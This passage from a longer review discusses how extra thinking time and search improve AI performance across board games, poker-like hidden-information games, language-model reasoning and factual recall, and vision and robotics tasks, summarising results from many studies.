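The network did not change between rows, so nearly all of the 1,593-point rise came from thinking longer. The table may slightly understate the value of the deepest searches, because they followed up to 16 lines at once, and each line had to start before the results of the others were available.

A better network can replace a lot of search. Braun also trained a smaller network with about a thirteenth of the full network's parameters. With 100,000 searches per move, the smaller network reached 2,873 points, roughly what the full network reached with 1,000 searches.

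In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured the trade-off between training and search in Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved copies at many stages of training, and had them play one another. On the 9×9 board, Jones varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move. Each tenfold increase in training computation let a program reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search. For example, a program that needed to search 300 positions per move would need only about 20 after ten times as much training.

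Jones was surprised that computation during play could so easily replace training, having thought of it as much less demanding. Jones later reasoned that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. However, training is done once and search is repeated on every move, so extra training makes most sense for a program that will play many games.

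Between random play and perfect play, a program with twice its opponent's training computation won about two thirds of the games. Near perfect play, more computation stopped improving results. Jones compared the two-thirds win rate to a contest in which each player draws random numbers and the highest number wins. A player who draws twice as many numbers has a two in three chance of holding the highest. Jones said the match might be a coincidence, but it would be consistent with extra computation mainly providing more candidate strategies. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar gains from training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, but the rate at which training and search computation can be traded for each other comes from Hex alone.

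### Search when cards are hidden

Unlike a chess program, a poker program can't analyze a position without considering what it would have done in a different one. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player bets another $100 on the last round. The opponent has to pay $100 for a chance to win $200, so calling breaks even if one bet in three is a bluff. The opponent should fold if the player bluffs less often than that, and always call if the player bluffs more often. How often to bluff with a weak hand therefore depends on how often the player would bet with a strong one. The player also has to bluff at random, because an opponent could exploit a pattern.

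Poker programs look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. They approach it by playing against themselves many times and shifting toward the choices that would have worked better.

To search in the middle of a hand, a program has to work out a strategy for all the cards that either player might hold, including cards it wasn't dealt. In two-player Texas hold'em there are at most about 1.6 million such combinations, which fit easily in a computer's memory. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes this kind of search as key to superhuman play in no-limit Texas hold'em, where the program Libratus beat top professionals. Its successor Pluribus, which played against several people at once, could search only by using shortcuts specific to poker.

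Zhang and Sandholm built a program called Obscuro for Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. A complete analysis must cover what each player knows about what the other knows, and so on, which can involve 10¹⁸ positions. Obscuro ignores the most distant layers. It keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen, usually up to a million, and picks a few hundred at random. It then alternates between looking further ahead from these positions and recalculating an approximate equilibrium. This shortcut isn't guaranteed to find the best strategy, but Obscuro beat the world's top-ranked player 16–4.

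The search contributed much of this strength. Zhang and Sandholm replaced Obscuro's evaluation function, taken from Stockfish, with a crude one that counts only pieces and visible squares. This version still scored 55% against the previous best program, though only 18% against the full Obscuro.

They also doubled Obscuro's thinking time eight times, from a sixteenth of a second per move to 16 seconds, and played 10,000 games at each step. The table shows their results, converted to Elo points, alongside those of the ordinary chess engine from the TalkChess thread.

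| Doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess engine | 144 | 133 | 112 | 101 | 93 | 73 | 59 | 51 | 766 |
| Obscuro | 44 | 45 | 47 | 28 | 26 | 16 | 17 | 16 | 239 |

Draws can't explain Obscuro's smaller gains, because at most 16% of its games were drawn. Luck probably explains some of the difference. When a player has to guess where a piece is hidden, the better guess sometimes loses, and more thinking can't reveal the piece. The two programs also started from different levels and search in different ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from the hidden information.

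### Exact rules and a known goal

All of these programs have the exact rules of their game, including what counts as winning, so they can try out millions of legal continuations without making a real move.

More thinking time doesn't always help, even in a game with exact rules. Blass imagines a game that ends after 20 moves, where the winner depends on whether the number of possible continuations, which is enormous, is odd or even. If counting them takes 24 hours, a program with two hours to think plays no better than a program with one. Search helps in chess because a position a few moves ahead is usually easier to judge than the current one, so looking further ahead gives a better estimate.

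Outside games, a program usually has to rely on a model of the world that is partly wrong, and the errors add up as it looks further ahead. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, it gets a whole sequence of 50 steps right only about 60% of the time. Searching more widely can even lead to a worse choice, because the program picks the plan with the highest estimated value, which may be the plan whose value the model overestimates most.

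The gains measured in games are a better guide to formal proofs, where a computer can check every step against fixed rules, than to negotiation. Zhang and Sandholm list negotiation, business and finance among the real activities that involve hidden information, as poker does. But Obscuro has a complete list of legal moves, and its opponent's loss is always its gain. A negotiator can make an offer nobody had considered, may not know what the other side wants, and can sometimes find a deal that benefits both sides.

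## Language models given more thinking on reasoning and knowledge questions

Game programs search using exact rules. Language models also answer questions that have no such rules, so they give a broader test of which tasks gain from more thinking.

### Early results from prompting

In 2024, users could usually make the same language model answer at once or reason first by changing the instructions. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared the two approaches. Writing a chain of thought first raised average scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking a coin through a series of flips), 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 points in logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose from 56.1 to 56.8.

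Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of school and professional subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. On the other questions, models did almost as well when they answered at once.

Sprague and colleagues split problems into planning and execution. A model first turned a word problem into a short computer program. They then compared three ways of getting the answer: the model stated the program's result immediately, the model worked through the program step by step, or a computer ran the program. On many datasets, most of the benefit of extra thinking came from working through the steps rather than from having a plan. Running the program on a computer usually gave the best results. Much of the extra thinking therefore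 went into calculation that ordinary software does faster and more reliably.

These models predate the widespread use of reasoning models, so the results may not hold for models trained to think at length. The comparison also slightly favored chain-of-thought answers because they used more computation than direct answers.

### A common scale for ability

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) is a much larger test from Meta that uses current methods. Experts wrote 820 problems that combine several kinds of thinking but need only widely available knowledge. In one, a historian has a letter dated October 1955 with a ZIP code in its letterhead and asks which building hosted the meeting it describes. ZIP codes did not exist until 1963, so the meeting probably never happened. To measure the effect of thinking, the researchers ran each of 11 models at several thinking levels, for a total of 35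 combinations of model and thinking level.

Percentages are a poor way to compare such gains, because five extra points may be easy to get on one set of problems and hard on another. Patel and colleagues therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing. They converted each score *p*, the share of the marks an answer earned, into *y* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and then fitted

*y* = *a*(θ − *b*) + γ + random error.

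Here θ is the ability of a model at one thinking level, *b* is the difficulty of the problem, and *a* is how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. The last term, γ, corrects for the leniency of the AI judge that marked the answer. A model whose ability equals a problem's difficulty should get half the marks from an average judge. On a problem with *a* = 1, close to the median, raising θ by 0.42 raises the expected score from 50% to about 60%. Abilities ranged from −1.65 for an older model without thinking to 1.63 for GPT-5.4 Pro at its highest setting.

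The method leaves out attempts that return nothing, which are more common when models think for a long time. GPT-5.4's plain average fell from 62.0% to 61.6% between its high and extra-high settings because more attempts failed, while its estimated ability rose from 1.21 to 1.23. Leaving out failures is reasonable for measuring the quality of completed answers, but it overstates the benefit of long thinking for someone with a deadline, since a few high-thinking settings returned nothing on 8% to 13% of attempts. Some of these attempts ran out of time, a problem that faster hardware would reduce.

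### Which problems gained at each step

The table shows the average rise in ability for four of the seven categories.

| Type of problem | Low to medium thinking | Medium to high thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial and intuitive | +0.42 | about +0.12 |
| Quantitative | +0.37 | +0.22 |
| Logical | +0.31 | +0.26 |
| Following constraints | +0.17 | +0.21 |

Spatial and intuitive problems gained most from the first increase in thinking but, along with world knowledge, were among those that gained least from the second. Their second gain was well below that of logical problems. The total gains across both increases were nearly equal, at about 0.59 for quantitative problems, 0.57 for logical ones and 0.54 for spatial ones. These totals are approximate because the second average includes GPT-5.4 Pro, which has no low setting.

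This supports only part of the computational prediction. Logic and mathematics kept improving the longest, but their total gains were not much larger. Problems with images gained somewhat less than text problems at both steps.

Two features of the test make the comparison less precise. An AI system assigned each problem to one main category, but most problems need several skills, so extra thinking may have helped on a "spatial" problem because it also involved arithmetic. The differences between pure skills could therefore be larger than those in the table. Each company also defines its own "low", "medium" and "high" settings, so one step up may add far more thinking than another.

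The contrast between reasoning and knowledge is clearer with the finer labels that the problem writers chose by hand. Patel and colleagues give two conflicting sets of figures for these labels, but in both, going from low to high thinking helped about twice as much on problems labeled temporal reasoning or planning as on those labeled geography or chemistry. It helped at least somewhat for every common label.

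The gain from more thinking depended more on the model than on the type of problem. From low to high thinking, Claude 4.6 Opus gained 0.92 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 0.17. GPT-5.4 Pro gained only 0.012 from high to extra-high thinking, which could easily be chance. The open-weight model Gemma 4 31B gained about one unit from no thinking to medium thinking.

### Recalling stored facts

If thinking can't supply missing facts, it should help least when a model answers factual questions from memory. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 14 reasoning models on three sets of questions, without letting the models look anything up. They instructed most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say they didn't know.

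For most models, longer thinking did not reliably raise accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed. On questions that combine several facts, GPT-5 gained a few points between the low and medium settings, then stopped improving even though its reasoning more than doubled in length again. Gemini 2.5 models gained more than six points on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, when their thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. According to Zhao and colleagues, this was because the smaller budgets often cut the models off before they had finished.

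Longer thinking changed how often models answered. On SimpleQA, the share of questions that GPT-OSS-20B answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points from low to high effort, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. Grok-3 mini gave fewer wrong answers after longer thinking, but in 93% of those cases it declined to answer instead of answering correctly. Whether longer thinking was useful therefore depends partly on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

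The transcripts suggest confirmation bias as one reason for the extra errors. In one example, GPT-OSS-20B first proposed that someone had received an honor "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and ended up fairly sure of the date, which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues also see evidence of this bias in the timing of errors, since final wrong answers first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. But the reasoning was more than eight times as long at high effort, so the wrong answers tended to appear after more thinking than at low effort. This makes the timing weaker evidence than the invented details.

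### When thinking does help recall

Two other studies found that thinking helps models recall facts. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with reasoning on and off. Each question was asked up to 100 times, and the study measured the share of questions that got at least one right answer. Reasoning raised this share for every model on both sets of questions, and in some cases nearly doubled it. A user who gets only one answer would often see a smaller benefit. Questions that needed several steps did not gain more than simple ones, so the benefit seems to come from better recall rather than deduction.

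Some of the benefit did not depend on what the model wrote. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a single try rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the sentence only once helped less, which suggests the extra computation itself improved accuracy. On SimpleQA questions, the benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

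Real reasoning worked better than filler because it brought up related facts. The researchers extracted these facts from the transcripts, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This list alone recovered most of the benefit. But when the model made up facts during its reasoning, its final answer was also more likely to be wrong.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separated facts that models never stored from facts they stored but couldn't retrieve. The researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if a model could usually supply it when shown the text leading up to it. It counted as known only if the model could usually answer four different questions about it. For example, one fact was that the band Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club. A model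 might name the venue when asked about the band but fail to name the band when asked about the venue.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 26% to 34% of them. With thinking, that fell to 11% or 12%. Across the models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that a model could not recall directly, and at most about 20% of those it had not stored. Thinking improved recall of rare facts more than popular ones. Models could often pick out the right answer from a list even when they couldn't produce it, which is further evidence that they had stored the facts.

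Zhao and colleagues disagree with the other two studies less than it appears, because they compared some thinking with more thinking, while the other two mainly compared thinking with none. Together, the results show that the benefit of thinking rises early and then levels off, and Zhao and colleagues also note that switching thinking on can help. The computational prediction therefore underestimated how much work it can take to retrieve a stored fact, but was right that thinking does little for facts a model never learned.

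### Holding and updating information

Keeping track of information during a task is different from remembering a fact learned in training. A model that has to follow a coin through twenty flips, for example, can use a chain of thought as scratch paper. Coin tracking is a symbolic task, and symbolic tasks had the largest gains in the papers that Sprague and colleagues reviewed.

One procedural problem in GIM asks for a rewritten story in which every second word takes an Old English form, but only if the word before it starts with a vowel. A single counting mistake throws off every later decision, and leading models earned about half the marks on average. Procedural problems gained 0.37 from low to medium thinking, as much as quantitative ones. In one of the two sets of label figures, problems labeled "memory handling" gained 0.76 from low to high thinking, and those labeled "knowledge" gained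 0.57.

Parallel attempts are a poor substitute for a chain of thought on long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested how reliably models carry out long series of steps. At each turn, the researchers either let Gemma 3 12B write a chain of thought or spent the same number of tokens on many direct answers and took a majority vote. Voting improved the results only slightly, and far less than the chain of thought did. This fits the hypothesis of Liu and colleagues that some problems need steps in sequence, since the model still had to do all the updating for a turn at once in each direct answer.

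### Tasks that longer thinking made worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. They found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, so they built their own tests.

In the simplest tasks, models had to count someone's items, such as an apple and an orange. The answer was always two, but the researchers added computer code or irrelevant statements about probability. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the mathematical distractions and to about 80% with the code. Its transcripts show that it tried to use every detail in the question, even after considering the simple answer. OpenAI's o3 was less affected by these distractions, but it made mistakes when a trivial question resembled a famous paradox.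 Adding more distractions then improved its accuracy, probably because they made the resemblance harder to notice.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, some models moved away from sensible initial assumptions and relied on details that seemed relevant but had little to do with grades. Giving the models a few worked examples largely fixed this, presumably because the examples showed which details mattered.

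The results for logic puzzles depended on how the researchers varied the length of the reasoning. When they set the thinking budget, several models did better with larger budgets. When each model instead answered every question five times at whatever length it chose, the longer answers were generally less accurate. This second result does not show that longer thinking caused the errors, since an attempt may run long because it has already gone wrong. The finding that chess players' slowest moves are often their worst has the same weakness. The declines with a set budget are stronger evidence that longer thinking itself did harm.

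Gema and colleagues chose these tasks to expose failures, so the results don't measure how common the failures are in ordinary use. The models they tested are also from 2025.

### Longer chains compared with repeated attempts

A model can use extra computation to make several separate attempts, revise one attempt or write a longer chain of thought. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares separate attempts and revision with a single full-length answer in five inexpensive reasoning models. It counts the cost of every step, including choosing between answers.

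On programming problems, the results depended mostly on how the final answer was chosen. Each model tried 100 problems, for 500 in total. Every problem came with a few public examples that a program could be run on, while hidden tests determined whether the program was correct.

| Method | Problems solved, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 419 |
| Three attempts, and the same model picks one | 376 |
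| The same, but using the first available program if the model fails to pick | 437 |
| Three attempts, keeping the program that passes the most public examples | 453 |
| At least one of the three attempts is correct | 457 |

For 457 problems, at least one of the three attempts was a correct program, but having the model choose among them did worse than a single attempt. Many of these losses occurred because models returned no choice. Running the programs on the public examples identified nearly all the correct ones and cost less.

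Unlike the programming problems, the mathematics problems have no examples to test an answer on. Letting a model make three attempts and choose among them raised accuracy by four points on average, and a majority vote did almost as well for less money. Qwen3-Next produced a correct answer to 38 of 60 problems but submitted a correct answer to only 30. Extra attempts helped less in mathematics than in programming with a good selection rule, as the theory of checkable tasks predicts, but the two sets of problems also differed in difficulty, which could explain part of the difference.

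Revising answers helped little. Only two of the models could fit a full critique and revision into their context window, the text a model can take into account at once. In mathematics, one went from 46 to 48 correct answers and the other from 31 to 30. Neither improved in programming. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds no demonstration that ordinary models produce better answers by revising than by starting over. It attributes this to models' tendency to get stuck repeating the same answers.

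The evidence for a single long chain of thought is more mixed. Several earlier studies that Yang and colleagues cite found that beyond some length, a longer chain does worse than separate attempts with the same budget. These findings seem to conflict with the results on long series of steps, where voting fell far short. The results probably differ because a chain has to be long enough to contain all the steps that depend on one another. Past that point, further thinking mostly repeats or second-guesses earlier work, and a fresh attempt has a better chance of avoiding the original mistake.

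Long chains also use more computing resources than their token counts suggest. To write each new token, a standard model looks back at all the earlier ones, a process called attention. The total work of attention grows roughly with the square of the chain's length, so a chain eight times as long needs about 64 times as much, while eight separate chains of the original length need only eight times as much. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, calculated that once a chain exceeds about 4,000 tokens, attention uses 10 to 1,000 times as many computing resources as the rest of the model's work, mainly because the hardware has to keep fetching data from memory.

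When they included this cost, small models with long thinking compared much less favorably. For Qwen3 models on competition mathematics, switching to a larger model was the better use of computing power up to about 14 billion parameters. Above that size, longer chains or more attempts were better. The threshold for another family of models was about 7 billion. Their figures for repeated attempts count a problem as solved if any attempt is right, so they apply only when a perfect checker is available.

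Extra attempts did not close the gap to a stronger model in mathematics either. In tests by Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best of the inexpensive models, solved 52 of 60 problems with three attempts at each and a choice among them, at about 18 cents per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 with one attempt at each, at about 10 cents per problem. At off-peak prices, DeepSeek would have cost slightly less than Opus.

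### What training has to supply

The large differences between models suggest that the benefit of thinking depends on what a model has learned. Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2025), in *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling*, studied this in a setting simple enough to analyze exactly. A small transformer is given examples of a linear rule, such as one that predicts a house's price from its size and age, and has to estimate how much weight the rule gives each feature. It answers at once during training, but during testing it repeatedly feeds its estimate back in and corrects it, which serves as its chain of thought.

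The model learns from its training data how large a correction to make at each step. Suppose one feature varies with strength λ in the test problems and roughly γ on average in training. With enough test examples, each step multiplies the remaining error in that feature's weight by about 1 − λ/γ. If λ is half of γ, the error halves at every step, and five steps reduce it to about 3% of its starting size. If the feature was rare in training, so that λ is 2.5 times γ, the factor is −1.5. Each correction then overshoots by more than the last, and after five steps the error is more than seven times its starting size. Extra thinking does harm in this case because the model keeps applying a correction that is too large for the problem.

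The same mathematics shows why difficult problems need more thinking. Javanmard and colleagues call a task hard if it depends on features that vary very little compared with the total variation, because the weights on those features are the slowest to learn. With 20 examples per training problem, their formula guarantees a hundredfold reduction in error after three steps for a task of hardness 9 and after 13 steps for a task of hardness 99. They conclude that the best training for long thinking is a varied set of hard tasks that cover the skills the model will need. Experiments with the larger GPT-2 architecture matched the theory.

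Linear regression is very different from ordinary questions, and nobody can list the skills that a question about history requires or measure how often they came up in training. The theory shows that thinking can fail when a model lacks relevant training, but it doesn't show how often this happens in large models. The GIM results are consistent with the theory. Claude 4 Opus gained 0.29 from low to high thinking, while the later Claude 4.6 Opus gained 0.92 on the same problems, though the two models may differ in much more than their reasoning training.

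Training may also explain part of the flat curve for factual questions. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that adding "think step-by-step" to a prompt raised GPT-OSS-20B's recall by 1.1 points on one set of trivia questions and 1.3 on another. The same words did not help on mathematics problems, perhaps because developers had already trained the model to reason well about those by rewarding correct answers. The gains are small, but they suggest that models don't yet use reasoning to recall stored facts as well as they could, and that with better training, longer thinking might recover more of them.

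## Visual tasks: more thinking and faster response

A faster system can think for longer about one image, or it can look at more images and react sooner. On simple visual tasks, longer thinking often helps little and sometimes makes the results worse. Reacting sooner can make a robot succeed where it would otherwise fail, even if it understands each image no better.

### How a model turns an image into tokens

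A vision-language model gives written answers to questions about images. Its encoder divides the image into patches and turns them into lists of numbers called visual tokens. An adapter converts these tokens into a form the language model can use alongside words, and often compresses them. The language model then uses the visual tokens and the question to generate an answer, with or without a chain of thought.

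Most models shrink large images to fit a pixel limit, so detail can disappear before any reasoning starts. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an image shrunk to 448 by 448 pixels, which becomes 256 tokens. A small object might cover three by three tokens, so the language model gets nine tokens for it. If the original photograph had 17 times as many pixels, a number plate 100 pixels wide shrinks to about 24, with three or four pixels across each character.

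The encoder normally runs once, and the chain of thought works from its output. By the data-processing inequality, written reasoning cannot restore detail lost in shrinking the image. The model can only guess that detail from the rest of the picture.

Such failures can look like poor reasoning. In *Lost in Perception* (2026), models retried image-based physics and geometry problems they had failed, this time with a correct description of the image. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 61% of the physics problems it had failed, but Llama 4 Maverick solved only 7%. Gemini had often misread the image, while Llama mostly lacked the physics knowledge or reasoning ability to solve the problems.

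### Gains in mathematics, losses on photographs

*On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis, 2026) tested nine ways of using more computation on 13 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The methods included writing a chain of thought, taking a vote among several chains, and having the model revise its own answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for direct answering and two of these methods on WeMath, a test of mathematics problems with images, and RealWorldQA, which asks about spatial relations in everyday scenes.

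| Model | WeMath, direct | Chain of thought | Vote | RealWorldQA, direct | Chain of thought | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 35.5 | 55.9 | 64.3 | 65.1 | 60.7 | 64.3 |
| InternVL-3.5-4B | 56.2 | 70.2 | 74.5 | 66.0 | 51.6 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 66.0 | 79.4 | 80.4 | 77.3 | 74.6 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.0 | 73.1 | 74.7 | 69.7 | 67.6 | 71.4 |

Extra thinking helped most of these models a great deal in mathematics, but a chain of thought made all four worse on RealWorldQA. Voting recovered all or most of the loss in three of them, which suggests that their reasoning had mainly added random errors. Voting did not help InternVL-3.5-4B, whose new errors must have been more consistent. It was also much slower than answering directly, taking Qwen3-VL-2B 40 seconds instead of 0.1, averaged over the tests.

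In other cases, reasoning raised scores or left them unchanged. A chain of thought raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on RealWorldQA from 69.5% to 72.0%. GPT-5.2, OpenAI's strongest model when the study was written, scored 73.6% with or without a chain of thought, and 77.8% when prompted to break the question into parts. Its score fell only when it revised its own answers, to 71.9%. On the mathematics questions of another test, a chain of thought raised GPT-5.2's score from 52% to 82%. The open models were prompted to reason, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, so their results provide little evidence about models trained to reason at length about images.

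### Whether reasoning crowds out the image

Sammani and colleagues think that models lose focus and build on their own wrong assumptions when they write more than a question needs. To test this, they cut the reasoning off at 300 tokens. Qwen3-VL-4B's chain-of-thought score fell by 11.3 points on WeMath but rose by 0.8 on RealWorldQA. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had lost 20 points on RealWorldQA by revising its answers, and the 300-token limit restored half of those points.

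They also measured the share of a model's attention that went to the image as the model wrote each token. This share peaked early and then declined, while attention to the model's own text grew. Deleting the visual tokens early in the reasoning lowered accuracy, but deleting them after about 200 tokens hardly affected it. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) found the same shift when it artificially lengthened a model's reasoning, and *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) found that reasoning models pay less attention to images than the models they were built from.

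Fading attention can't fully explain the losses, because it also occurs on WeMath, where longer reasoning helps. A model that has correctly written down the lengths and angles in a diagram can solve the problem without looking again, but it may also write down something false early on and never check it. Consistent with this, *Seeing Through the Chain* also found that when the reasoning contained no invented details, the final answer almost never did either. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) names a different cause, divergent thinking, which usually means producing many loosely connected ideas.

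### Simple visual skills in newer models

*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) compared six leading models with people and with specialized vision programs. GPT-6 Astra matched people at spatial reasoning about flat images (96.0 against 95.8) but trailed them in counting (82.7 against 94.0) and recognition (77.0 against 98.9). More reasoning helped Astra answer spatial questions and locate objects in three dimensions. A model may recognize a chair at once but still need several steps to work out its position, size and orientation. The gains leveled off when the task was to trace the outlines of objects. Higher reasoning settings cost up to 13 times as much as the lowest, sometimes for a small improvement.

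These models still fail many simple questions in harder tests. *HumanSightBench* (2026), by Su, Lin and colleagues, includes only questions that three people all answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra solved 65.6% of the questions within three tries, and 27.5% of those about counting. The test excludes questions that models already answered reliably, which explains why the counting score is so much lower than the one from Rasheed and colleagues. *HumanSightBench* therefore shows that hard cases remain, but not how common they are.

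The computational account predicted that visual search would benefit from speed about as much as chess does. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested tasks of this kind in *An Exam for Active Observers*, such as following a rope through many crossings or finding all the patches that match a template. People solved 96.1% of the items, averaging 34 seconds per item. GPT-5.5 solved 2.4% without reasoning, the same as without the image. At its highest reasoning setting, it solved 10.6% and cost nearly a hundred times as much per item. Spending 31 times as much on Claude Fable 5 did not improve its score.

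The prediction therefore failed for these models, at least when they reasoned only in words. On three of the path-following tasks, the models usually went wrong at the first or second step, and none completed a path. Reasoning longer after such a mistake only extends the wrong path. The test has just 85 items. It also predates GPT-6 Astra, so newer models may do better.

Other recent tests give mixed results:

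- *CueClash* (2026) asked about three-dimensional relations in pictures. A chain of thought left Claude Opus 5.5 at 86% and GPT-5.5 at 78%, while supplying the objects' coordinates raised them to 96% and 94%. However, a high reasoning setting raised GPT-5.5 from 33% to 57% on one group of questions where the flat picture suggested the wrong answer.
- In *FlowBench* (2026), maximum effort made Claude Fable 5.1 slightly worse at judging which objects were nearer, from 82.8% to 79.3%. It did best on questions that it could solve by listing objects and distances in words.
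- *CaveBench* (2026) tested reasoning about physical mechanisms. More effort raised an OpenAI model from 59.5% to 74.0% and lowered a Gemini model from 15.5% to 8.0%. The OpenAI model went from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums and from 70% to 50% on materials under load, but each of those figures rests on ten cases.
- In *BVB* (2026), models rebuilt videos as computer-generated scenes. More effort generally made the scenes look more like the originals, but did not improve details such as the number of objects.

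Reasoning in words seems to help once a model can express the relevant facts in words. That would also explain why thinking helped somewhat less on image problems in GIM than on text problems.

### Looking again

A model can look at an image again while it reasons. OpenAI's o3 made it common for models to crop and enlarge parts of an image while thinking. The survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) also describes tools that extract text from the image or alter it to support the next step.

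Ge and colleagues asked three open models about small details in large photographs, with and without an enlarged crop of the correct region. When the full photograph was reduced to one-seventeenth of its original pixel count, adding the crop raised accuracy from 48–59% to 91–95%. These gains are far larger than those from written reasoning on RealWorldQA.

New information from the crop explains only part of the improvement. Ge and colleagues also enlarged the pixels that the model had already received, which adds no information. Across three sets of questions, this fixed 47% to 73% of the errors that a full zoom fixed, even when the first image was shrunk the most. Enlarging a random region fixed 1% to 3%. New pixels were necessary for 23% to 50% of the corrected errors at that level of shrinking, and for 12% to 23% when the first image had a quarter of the original pixels.

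Enlargement works because it spreads the same pixels over more tokens. The object that had nine tokens might now have 256, so the encoder does far more computation on it. Many of these tasks are therefore compute-limited, but the extra computation has to go into processing the image rather than generating text. A fast enough system could enlarge every part of an image instead of choosing one. Using 256 tokens for each block of nine would take about 28 times as many tokens as the original image. It might also introduce new mistakes, since zooming turned some right answers into wrong ones.

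Models that choose their own crops have gained much less. In *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the models Ge and colleagues used. One version received the crops it asked for, and the other received only a note that the image had been skipped. On the same kind of small-detail questions, the first scored 78.5% and the second 78.0%. The original model scored 80.6% by answering directly, so learning to crop had not improved the score.

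The two findings are compatible because zooming in can help a great deal, but only if the crop covers the right region. Ge and colleagues always supplied that region. When models chose the crops themselves, only 57% contained the object in question, according to an earlier finding cited by Shao and colleagues.

More capable models have gained more from tools. When Zhang and colleagues let models write programs and edit images, Claude Fable 5 solved 50.6% of the items, up from 3.5% without these tools. It did well when a program could cut out a shape and compare it with others, but poorly when it had to follow a path. Programs often failed on realistic textures, such as by treating a shadowed hedge as an open corridor, and the models did not detect these errors. The three systems tested took 12 to 15 minutes per item, about 25 times as long as a person. Faster hardware could shorten that time,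 but would not by itself help a model detect errors in its programs.

Drawing new images while thinking has worked less well so far. In *MentisOculi* (2026), versions of Gemini that produced pictures as they reasoned often did worse than versions that reasoned only in text.

### Reacting sooner

In driving, robotics and tracking, the scene changes while the system is thinking. Suppose a car is traveling at 30 meters per second (108 km/h), and its software brakes only after detecting an obstacle in three successive frames. If each frame takes 100 milliseconds to process, the car covers 9 meters before it brakes. If each takes 25 milliseconds, it covers 2.25 meters. Braking at 7 meters per second squared then takes another 64 meters. If the faster system stops the car just short of the obstacle, the car with the slower system would hit it at about 35 km/h, although both systems are equally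 accurate on every frame.

More frames per second also make tracking easier. If two cyclists ride at 8 meters per second, one a meter behind the other, each moves 80 centimeters between frames at ten frames per second. The second cyclist then appears only 20 centimeters from where the first one was, so a program that matches each object to the nearest earlier position will confuse them. At 40 frames per second, each moves only 20 centimeters between frames, and the same program matches them correctly.

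Extra frames can improve understanding too, because they contain new information. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.9 points higher with up to 500 frames than with 10. More reasoning helped less reliably. Raising the effort setting from high to extra high lowered the model's score by 14 points on questions about what had happened earlier.

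*VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu et al., 2026) measured how delay affects robots controlled by models that turn camera images and a spoken-style instruction into arm movements. Each condition was run 200 times in a simulator. When the task was to set a bowl down on a plate moving at 0.1 meters per second, the model π0.5 succeeded 71.5% of the time with no delay and 40.5% with a delay of 100 milliseconds. Picking up a moving bowl was less sensitive to delay, with success falling from 86.5% to 74.0%. When the target was almost still, even a 200-millisecond delay changed the results by only a few percentage points.

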